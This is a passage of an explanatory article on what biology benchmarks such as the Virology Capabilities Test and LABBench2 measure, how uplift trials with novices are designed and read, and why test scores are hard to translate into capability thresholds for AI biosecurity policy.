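# Biology benchmark scores and the difficulty of predicting when AI becomes useful for biological work

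## Benchmark scores, capability thresholds and usefulness

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models with each other or with people. Most of the tasks are written questions, such as why an experiment failed, which step in a procedure contains an error, or what a figure shows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now outscore specialists on many of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions concern troubleshooting in virus laboratories. The leading model got 43.8% right, and virologists answering within their own fields got 22.1%.

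The largest trial of whether AI models help beginners in the laboratory found no significant gain, although scores like these suggest a large one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose models that did well on biology benchmarks and gave them to people with minimal laboratory experience. Of the 77 people who had the models, 4 completed the core work, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, according to Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

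It is difficult to predict from test scores what level of ability AI needs before it changes what people achieve in biology. This is partly because biological work has several stages, and partly because people use "threshold" and "useful" in more than one sense.

### What biological work consists of

An experimental project runs in a loop. Researchers choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, run it, interpret the result and use what they learned to try again. Bioengineers call their version the design-build-test-learn cycle. A project may repeat the loop many times before it produces anything, because experiments often fail, and often for no obvious reason.

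Choosing a question and designing an experiment are mostly desk work, such as reading papers, searching databases, comparing DNA sequences and writing a plan. Biologists use the term in silico for tasks that someone can do entirely on a computer or on paper. The experiment itself takes place in a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical samples. It draws on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Reading the result can be either desk work or lab work, since a researcher judges whether cells look healthy at the bench but analyzes sequencing data at a desk.

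OpenAI contrasts biology with mathematics and theoretical physics, where people can check an idea rigorously without a physical experiment. Most advances in biology depend on running an experiment, repeating it and checking the outcome in the laboratory, so a correct experimental plan is not a finished result in the way a correct proof is.

Models also perform better at some desk stages than others. Data analysis offers some of the best evidence of expert-level performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic built a set of 99 questions on real, noisy datasets. Its model Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, and about 30% of the 23 that no expert had solved. When it did solve one of those 23, it typically succeeded in only one or two of five attempts,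 so a scientist could not count on getting the answer. The figures also come from the model's developer.

Raw laboratory data tend to be messier than published data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, on the grounds that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The charts and images scientists select for their papers may show little of this.

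Deciding what to try next looks harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) on 20 decision points from real laboratory records. The paper gave each agent only the records that existed at the time and graded its choice of what to do next against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the same next experiment as the laboratory, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The laboratory's choice may not always have been the only sensible one.

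A single task often mixes desk work and bench work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines a task from the 2025 trial that required participants to choose pieces of DNA from a list and then join them by hand. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, but only 29 of them used a combination of pieces and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Many of the failures therefore began in the desk work, where one would expect a language model to help most.

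When every stage of a task must succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In an invented example, a novice has a 60% chance of producing a sound design and a 10% chance of then carrying it out correctly, so the chance of finishing is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. If an AI model raises the first chance to 90% but doesn't help with the lab work, the chance of finishing rises to 9%. That is a 50% increase, but in a group of 77 people it means only about two more would finish. Active Site similarly notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result of its own trial.

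### Three things called a threshold

Discussions of AI and biology use the word "threshold" for three different things, and a model can cross one without crossing the others.

- A score line is a mark on a test. A common choice is the expert baseline, the score that human specialists obtain on the same questions. Anyone with access to the test and the model can check whether the model has passed it.
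- A usefulness threshold is the level of ability at which having the AI changes the results of real work. Nobody sets it. Researchers can only look for it, by comparing people who have the AI with similar people who do not.
- An action threshold is the level at which a developer or a government has decided to do something, such as restrict access to a model. Somebody chooses it, and may choose it cautiously.

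In policy documents, "capability threshold" usually means an action threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), for example, defines capability thresholds as predefined capabilities at which developers deem additional safety measures necessary. Others use the phrase for the point at which users can do something new, and a claim about where that point lies could be false.

The gap between a score line and a usefulness threshold is easier to see in driving than in biology. Active Site uses the comparison of memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how someone will drive. A chatbot that answers every question in the written driving test correctly has passed the score line, and it may well outscore driving instructors. But if half a class of learners used it for a month while the other half had only the manual, about the same number in each half could pass the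 road test. Learners in both halves could still stall on hills and misjudge gaps in traffic, because avoiding those mistakes takes practice. The chatbot's score would be genuine, but it would reflect knowledge that the learners could already get from the manual.

Biology is less clear-cut than driving because novices also fail when they lack knowledge or act on bad advice, and a better model could help with both. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that models made in the 2025 trial. Only another trial can show whether correct advice would have led to more finished experiments.

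*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* says more broadly that most biology benchmarks measure what models know, not what they can do.

A usefulness threshold is harder to define. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes a demanding one for beginners, based on uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve without it. By its definition, "real uplift" occurs when AI raises an untrained person's practical skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. Someone who only knows more about the task, or gets halfway through it sooner, has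 not reached that threshold. A laboratory manager might reasonably accept a much lower threshold, such as saving a week. If AI's help grows gradually as models improve, there may also be no sharp threshold.

Action thresholds should depend on usefulness, because the reason to restrict a model is what people could do with it, but developers have to infer usefulness from tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which it did on the ground that it could not clearly rule the risk out.

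The numbers and words that define action thresholds are often unclear. Ho and Berg cite one developer's test that set the danger threshold at five times the performance of people using the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, is 125%, and the developer did not publish the range of possible scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn the wording of three large developers into a common numerical minimum for biological risk, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support one.

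Governments have sometimes used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy for its ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators can apply such thresholds without running any biology tests, but the thresholds have no direct connection to what anyone can do in a laboratory.

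### Useful to whom, for what, compared with what

A model's usefulness depends on who is using it, for what task, and what they would use instead, but a benchmark score describes only the model. The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with specialists who work without it, while the 2025 trial compared novices who had AI with novices who did not. Even if a model outscored every living virologist on the test, its score would not show how far a novice could get with its help.

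Users differ in what they can do with an answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong reply, while novices may not know what to ask next or notice that something is missing. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, that experts from a neighbouring field may use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge, and that specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than a new basic competence. This is plausible, but it is based largely on reasoning about users rather than on measurements of how different users perform with the same model.

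The benefit of AI also varies by task. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital work and much less with physical work. They cite a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the 2025 trial's results do not fit this pattern neatly. Participants with AI did somewhat better at keeping human cells alive, which is hands-on work (69% succeeded, against 55% of those without AI), and no better at assembling DNA, which begins with a good deal of computer analysis (16% against 18%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results suggest caution about assuming that a model, particularly an older one, will help with a task because it is done on a computer.

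A model's measured usefulness depends as much on what it is compared with, although this gets less attention. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results to create a group without AI, so their participants used a version of the internet that most people no longer see. OpenAI's policy on biological risk, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model that looks very useful by that standard could add little for a laboratory that already has last year's model and is deciding whether to pay for the new one.

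### Who needs the prediction

Scientists who plan research need to know which parts of their work AI will speed up, because equipment and staff take years to put in place. Béchard reports in *Scientific American* that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks will build an automated laboratory, due to open by 2030. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told him that models would not be enough without laboratories to test their proposals. People planning such a laboratory have to guess whether thinking of experiments or running them will be the slower step by the time it opens.

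AI developers must decide on safeguards before they release a model, which usually leaves too little time for a laboratory trial. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers notes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Developers therefore have to rely on quicker tests and judge what those tests predict. They may release a model that helps someone cause harm if they underestimate its usefulness, or withhold help from legitimate researchers if they overestimate it.

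Governments face the same two errors, often within a single programme. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines with AI, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Sella Nevo, who directs the centre for AI and security at the research institute RAND, told the newspaper that nobody knows exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance, or who will try to exploit them first. He argues for building preventive measures now, without waiting to find out.

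## What biology benchmarks measure

Benchmark developers write the questions, choose the answer format, set the grading rule and usually measure how specialists perform on the same questions. Each of these decisions affects the final score, sometimes by more than a year's progress in the models.

### How a question becomes a score

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse introduced in 2024, was among the first benchmarks to test biologists' practical work instead of textbook knowledge. Its questions involved finding facts in research papers, reading figures and tables, looking up database entries, handling DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. They were multiple choice, which made the answers easy to grade. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) lists other simplifications made to suit the models of the time. LAB-Bench supplied DNA sequences as text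 inside the question, though a biologist would normally have them in a file. It also supplied each figure as a separate image, without the rest of the paper.

In the troubleshooting questions, the model has to find an error that the writers added to a published procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones that arise in practice. They also point out that anyone who follows a published procedure can look up the correct version, so it is unclear what skill these questions measure.

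The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower and harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure the practical knowledge needed to work in a virus laboratory. Virologists wrote the questions, many of which include images, so that a web search would not turn up the answers. They chose methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse, but left out openly hazardous material. The original test has 322 questions, and the 2026 revision, VCT-V2, has 279.

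Much of the VCT's difficulty comes from the marking. Each question in the current version presents between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose that every question had six statements, and that a virologist judged each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer would be 0.78<sup>6</sup>, or about 22%, which is close to what the virologists actually scored. Someone who judged 87% of the statements correctly would score about 43%, nearly double, despite knowing only slightly more. This calculation is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and people's errors tend to cluster, but it shows how virologists could score 22% while judging most statements correctly.

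Strict marking makes lucky guesses rare. Someone guessing at random on six statements would get them all right about once in 64 attempts, compared with once in four on an ordinary four-option question.

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 608 bioengineering items collected from 22 research groups in North America, Europe and Asia. The groups wrote 380 ordinary multiple-choice questions, of which 359 count towards the published results. In another 218 items, the model writes an abstract for a research paper after reading the rest of it. The last 10 items concern experimental images and graphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had the best multiple-choice score, 90%. A much smaller model that can run on consumer hardware scored 85%. Of the 359 counted questions, 164 are about experiments and 195 are about concepts, and nearly every model scored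 lower on those about experiments.

Written answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. Ye and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to compare the abstract each model wrote with the original, and the best average in any subfield was 0.72. The real abstracts of two different papers on the same research question had an average similarity of 0.43. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small, inexpensive models, had the most consistent scores. This suggests that scores may depend more on sounding like the original than on understanding the paper well.

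Other benchmarks use a panel of AI models as judges, or software that checks whether a proposed DNA design works in simulation. Even simple marking can go wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the grading software treat their answers as missing. Beam's developer, Reflection, removed the sign before marking.

### What "outperforms 94% of experts" means

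The best-known claim about the VCT, from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, is that in 2025 OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, outscored 94% of expert virologists. SecureBio gave each virologist questions that matched their expertise and compared their score with the model's score on the same questions. Even so, o3 got more than half of the questions on the whole test wrong.

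The 94% therefore ranks o3 against the virologists who took the test. It does not mean that o3 answered 94% of the questions correctly, or that it would be more useful in a laboratory than 94% of virologists. Virologists at work can look at the sample, run another control or ask a colleague, but those taking the test had only the question and the internet. Any expert baseline also depends on how much time people have and how hard they try, and Laurent and colleagues repeat a warning about the human scores on LAB-Bench's DNA cloning questions, which models have since overtaken.

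A ranking also gives a model the same credit for beating a virologist by one question as for beating her by twenty. When the comparison covers only a few questions, one lucky answer can decide it. On World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

Ranking models against experts also stops being informative once a model outperforms every expert, because later models can score higher but can't rank higher. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the VCT and outperformed 75% of the virologists, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed all the virologists, as Gemini 3.1 Pro already had.

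The first model that outscored the typical virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the laboratory trial in which novices gained little from AI.

The table below gives recent scores on SecureBio's written tests. The scores come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 and from *Beam Model Technical Report*, which covers 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the current best scores are probably higher.

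| Test | Specialists | Recent model score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions | 22.1% on average | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| VCT-V2, the 107 questions without images | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | median below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | median below 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| World-Class Biology | mean below 14% | 53.2% (GPT-5.5) |

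The two VCT rows are not comparable because the second covers a revised version of the test without the images. In most of these tests, the specialists answered only some of the questions, usually those closest to their field, while the models answered all of them.

### How much the format matters

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require the model to write its own answer. Most of the literature questions come from contractors who have, or are working towards, a doctorate in biology or a related field. Other specialists checked over several rounds that each answer was correct and appeared only in the intended source. Some tasks are of a new kind, such as explaining why a panel of medical experts excluded a particular study from a review.

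Laurent and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025 on both benchmarks. Every model scored lower on LABBench2 in every group of tasks the two benchmarks share, by 26 to 46 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic demands, such as finding the right paper or working from a file.

Some of the drop occurs because the model can no longer guess from a list of options. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. A model that knows 60% of the answers would then score 70% with options and 60% without them. The difference cannot exceed 25 points, even for a model that knows nothing, so blind guessing is unlikely to fully explain a drop of 26 points or more. Options also help because a model may recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced,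 or rule out the wrong ones.

The questions also changed. Laurent and colleagues wrote most of them from scratch and made some deliberately harder, with longer procedures to troubleshoot and more obscure database entries to find. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the harder questions.

Comparisons within LABBench2 are more informative. It has about 100 questions on figures and another 100 on tables, each in three versions. The model receives the figure or table as an image in the first version, receives the whole paper in the second, and has to find the paper itself in the third. Scores fell from each version to the next, and Laurent and colleagues still see a substantial gap between models' ability to read a figure and their ability to find it.

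Putting a DNA sequence in a file instead of in the question made much less difference. Most models did almost as well, and two appeared to do better on long sequences. GPT-5.2 Pro scored low on these tasks only because its interface did not accept the right file types. But the models did very badly when they had to retrieve the sequence from a database, so finding the right source seems to have been a bigger obstacle than working with realistic material.

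The better version for judging a model's usefulness depends on how people use the model. A biologist who uploads a figure and asks what it shows needs the skill that the image version tests, which models are already good at. But when a biologist asks what is known about a gene, the model also has to find the right paper. LAB-Bench's format gave a fair idea of how useful models are for interpreting supplied figures, but made them look too useful for questions that require finding a paper.

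Laurent and colleagues note that LABBench2 still does not cover laboratory work, unclear goals or projects that take days or weeks. Research benchmarks such as BioMysteryBench are meant to be closer to real projects.

### Difficulty, discrimination and saturation

A percentage score gives every question the same weight, but some questions say much more than others about the difference between two models. Item response theory, a statistical method that researchers developed for school and psychological tests, takes this into account. In a common version, the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

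P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty level. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which test-takers got which questions right.

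An improvement in a model can be almost invisible on an easy question. For example, if a new model raises ability from 2 to 3, the chance of success goes from 95% to 99% on an easy question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, but from 18% to 50% on a hard question with a = 1.5 and b = 3.

As a benchmark becomes saturated, equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score. On a hypothetical test with 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the expected score rises from 74% to 88%, 94% and 98% as ability rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. The gains shrink from 14 points to 6 and then 4, so progress seems to be slowing. Someone with only the total scores could not tell whether the models had stopped improving or the test had no questions left that were hard for them.

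The theory also measures how much a question reveals about a test-taker. This measure, called the question's information, equals a²P(1 − P) in this version of the theory. Information is highest when the chance of success is 50%, and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. For a model with an ability of 3, the hard question provides about 23 times as much information as the easy one. Adding a fairly small number of well-chosen hard questions could therefore make a saturated test useful again.

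Many biology benchmarks were already saturated by 2025. Ho and Berg found that year that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it on most public biology benchmarks. They considered much of LAB-Bench saturated, as well as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge whose questions they compared to a science quiz. The VCT was the exception, and models still get more than 40% of it wrong.

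A test can stop distinguishing between models long before they reach 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 48.3% to 61% for the 13 open-weight models, and the top five are within one point of each other. The test has only 100 questions, so a different selection of similar questions could easily move a score by about five points. The order of the top five therefore means very little, although all five score well above the specialists.

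The ceiling may also be lower than 100%, because some of the remaining questions may be faulty. To check for this in BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues mixed the 20 questions that models most often got wrong with 20 that every model got right, and asked specialists to review them without telling them which were which. The specialists wanted to change or remove 16 of the 20 questions that models most often got wrong, but only 5 of the other 20. They often blamed unclear wording, or found more than one answer that an expert could defend. The team left all 21 of these questions out of the results.

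Item response theory can help find faulty questions. Stronger models should answer a hard but sound question correctly more often than weaker ones. If a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, strong models may do no better than weak ones, and the question's discrimination will be close to zero or negative. Both kinds of question have low success rates, so a benchmark's developers could easily mistake the faulty ones for evidence of what AI still cannot do.

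In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND applied the method to benchmarks of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could serve both research and misuse. They wanted to know what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

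This is good evidence that models are still improving, and that an average across all the tasks would understate the improvement. It is weaker evidence that models have improved most at dangerous work, because once they get nearly all the easy questions right, any further gain has to come from the hard ones, whatever their subject. The link between those tasks and real risks is also theoretical, and analyzing benchmark answers cannot test it.

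The simple formula treats ability as a single number, although a model may be good at reading figures and bad at searching databases. It also assumes that a very weak test-taker scores close to zero, so researchers need to add a term for guessing when the questions are multiple-choice. Finally, θ estimates whatever makes a model do well on these particular questions, so it can rise from 2 to 3 without the model becoming any more useful in a laboratory.

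### Predictive validity

A benchmark has predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict a later result that matters, such as how many people complete an experiment with a model's help. To measure this, researchers need both the scores and the results for several models. Even a benchmark with good questions has predictive validity for a particular task and kind of user only if people achieve more with the models that score higher.

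Psychologists say a test has content validity when it covers the right subject matter, which specialists can judge by reading the questions. The VCT probably has good content validity, because virologists wrote it about problems they meet in practice, and Ho and Berg considered it much more informative about real risks than the older benchmarks. But nobody can tell from reading the questions whether a model that scores 52% will help people more than a model that scores 44%.

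A benchmark can cover relevant material and still be a poor forecast of how much a model helps in the laboratory. If beginners fail mainly because their hands are unsteady or because they do not notice when something has gone wrong, a test of virology knowledge would forecast very little. A programming benchmark might forecast laboratory help fairly well, despite having no biology in it, if one general ability makes models better at both.

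Most improvements to biology benchmarks have been to their content. LABBench2 has more realistic tasks than LAB-Bench, and BioEVAL covers more branches of bioengineering. These changes make it more plausible that the scores predict something useful, but they do not show that the scores do. A harder, more realistic test could still rank models in an order unrelated to how much they help.

A small trial by Reflection illustrates one way to check whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people. Twenty people without a scientific background had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical and potentially dangerous laboratory project. Half used Beam and half used another open-weight model. The two models scored almost the same on the text questions of VCT-V2, 52% and 50.5%, but the Beam group's plans scored 0.4 on average and the other group's 6.6. However, 17 of the 20 plans scored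 zero, and one person produced about 85% of the second group's total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the result was not due to chance, it may have had little to do with knowledge. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while the other model refused at most 36%. Two models can have the same knowledge of virology but differ widely in what they will tell a user, and a knowledge test does not measure that difference.

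### What a high or a low score can establish

Ho and Berg's argument that a low score is reassuring holds only if the test could reveal the model's abilities. When LAB-Bench came out, its database questions were among the hardest, and models had little access to search tools. Their low scores reflected the lack of tools as much as the models' own limits. The same questions are still difficult for current models, but a reader could not have known this from the 2024 results.

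Refusals can also produce a low score. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, although those may have been the easier ones. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, its score doesn't distinguish a model that could have answered correctly from one that couldn't. This matters because a developer can change how often a model refuses without teaching it any biology.

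A low score is more reassuring on an easy test than on a hard one. World-Class Biology, for example, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so a model could fail all of it and still explain a basic technique well enough to help a beginner.

A high score shows that a model can correctly answer questions of that type, in that format and with those tools. On a test like the VCT, a high score also weakens the argument that models are harmless or useless because they only know what is in textbooks. Ho and Berg thought that passing the expert baseline on the VCT made it more credible that a model could help an amateur, since the test is hard and focuses on practical know-how, but they were still sceptical of inferring this from a question-and-answer test alone.

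High scores on a public test also become harder to trust over time. Laurent and colleagues have published the LABBench2 tasks online for others to use, so the tasks could end up in the training data of later models. If a later model scores much higher, its developer will have to show that it learned to do the work rather than just memorising the answers.

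## Uplift: the difference AI makes to a person's results

Uplift is the effect of AI on a person's results, meaning the difference between the result they get with AI and the result they would have gotten without it. Nobody can observe both, because someone who has solved a problem with a chatbot can't then solve it for the first time without one. Comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't gives an estimate of uplift.

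Researchers therefore compare a group that has the AI with a group that doesn't. If they assign people to the groups at random, the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't gives much weaker evidence, since the first group may be more motivated or better funded.

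People also use "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word implies an improvement, although an experiment may find that AI made no difference or made things worse. It also says that OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human users.

### Three ways to express the same result

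Suppose that a share p₀ of people succeed without AI and a share p₁ succeed with it. Researchers can express the uplift as:

- the absolute difference, p₁ − p₀
- the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀
- the odds ratio, [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. The same result can look very different under the three measures, as these invented cases show.

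| Without AI | With AI | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points | 1.2 | 4.8 |

AI increases the success rate fourfold in both of the first two cases, but among 100 people it produces three more successes in the first and 60 more in the second. The odds ratio differs between those two cases but is similar in the first and third. Readers often mistake the odds ratio for the risk ratio. The two are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio can be several times larger when success is common. A reader can calculate all three measures from the two success rates, but can't recover the rates from a single ratio.

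The absolute difference is usually the most useful for planning, because it shows how many more people succeed. A small difference can still matter if many people try, or if a single success could do great harm.

Ratios also tend to be smaller for skilled people. Someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double their success rate. Chan and colleagues argue that governments and other well-resourced groups may likewise gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high level. A modest improvement in what these groups can do could still have greater consequences, since they have specialist staff and advanced equipment.

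*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of harmful uplift. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. In a small study, this could easily be a false alarm. If 1% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 10 working without AI has about a 90% chance of having no successes, and one success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

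### What people would use instead

The uplift also depends on what the people without AI are allowed to use. In a hypothetical test, 5% of beginners solve a problem with no help, 15% with the internet, 30% with the internet and AI, and 45% with the internet and an experienced colleague. The uplift from AI is 25 percentage points compared with no help and 15 points compared with the internet alone. AI users do 15 points worse than beginners who have the internet and a colleague.

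Most studies of misuse compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the group without AI its usual search engines and documents, because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of information that anyone could look up.

Few studies compare AI with human help. In the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, all participants worked without human guidance, and those in the internet group could read online forums but not post questions. The trial therefore could not show whether AI can replace help from a colleague or from people on a forum. The comparison with human help may be the most relevant one for a scientist in a well-staffed laboratory, but it matters less for someone working alone.

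It is also becoming harder to compare people who use AI with people who don't. In a METR (2026) survey of software developers in its own study, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is likely too low. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal posted online, suggests comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. This would help someone decide whether a new model needs new safeguards, but it would not measure AI's total effect on people's abilities.

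### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The fourfold figure that Chan and colleagues cite for computer-based tasks comes from a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) defined novices as people with little or no experience of conducting complex biological experiments, and recruited two groups.

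The first had 10 people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six tests: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. Each person alternated between having AI and having only the internet.

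The second group had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Most of them did one long task, either Long-Form Virology, a six-part planning exercise, or one of three coding problems from a benchmark called ABC-Bench. Together the two groups covered eight sets of tasks, with time limits ranging from an hour and a half per question on most of the written tests to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

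People with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could check one model's answer against another's. The internet group used web search without AI summaries. Every 30 minutes, everyone submitted a best guess and their confidence in it.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The overall figure is 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is probably an odds ratio. The paper's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which sounds like a risk ratio, but the results section labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracy rates also fit an odds ratio better. They are about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a risk ratio of only about 3.4. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would give an accuracy of 18% with AI, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would give 21%. If the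 figure is an odds ratio and accuracy without AI is 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, argues that the multiplier sounds impressive only without the underlying rates, which show that competence remains low in absolute terms. Novices with AI did get most answers wrong, but several of these tests give no credit for partly correct answers, and even virologists score only about 22% on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues also counted the changes each answer needed to become correct, and novices with AI were again ahead on this more forgiving measure.

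The table below shows some of the average scores, with the difference and risk ratio calculated from them.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of the three coding problems | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
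| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

AI helped more on the VCT than on the Human Pathogen test when uplift is measured as a ratio, but less when it is measured as a difference. On another of the coding problems, both groups scored zero, so the uplift was zero, but only because the problem was too hard for everyone. A slightly easier version might have shown a large benefit.

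Long-Form Virology was the one set on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it. This would fit the LABBench2 results, where finding the right source was often the hardest part for models. If they are right, much of the measured uplift on other tasks may come from AI finding information faster than a beginner with a search engine, and the uplift would shrink for anyone who already has the right document. The evidence is thin, however, because the exercise involved about 15 people, whose version was missing part of the instructions.

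### Novices with AI against experts

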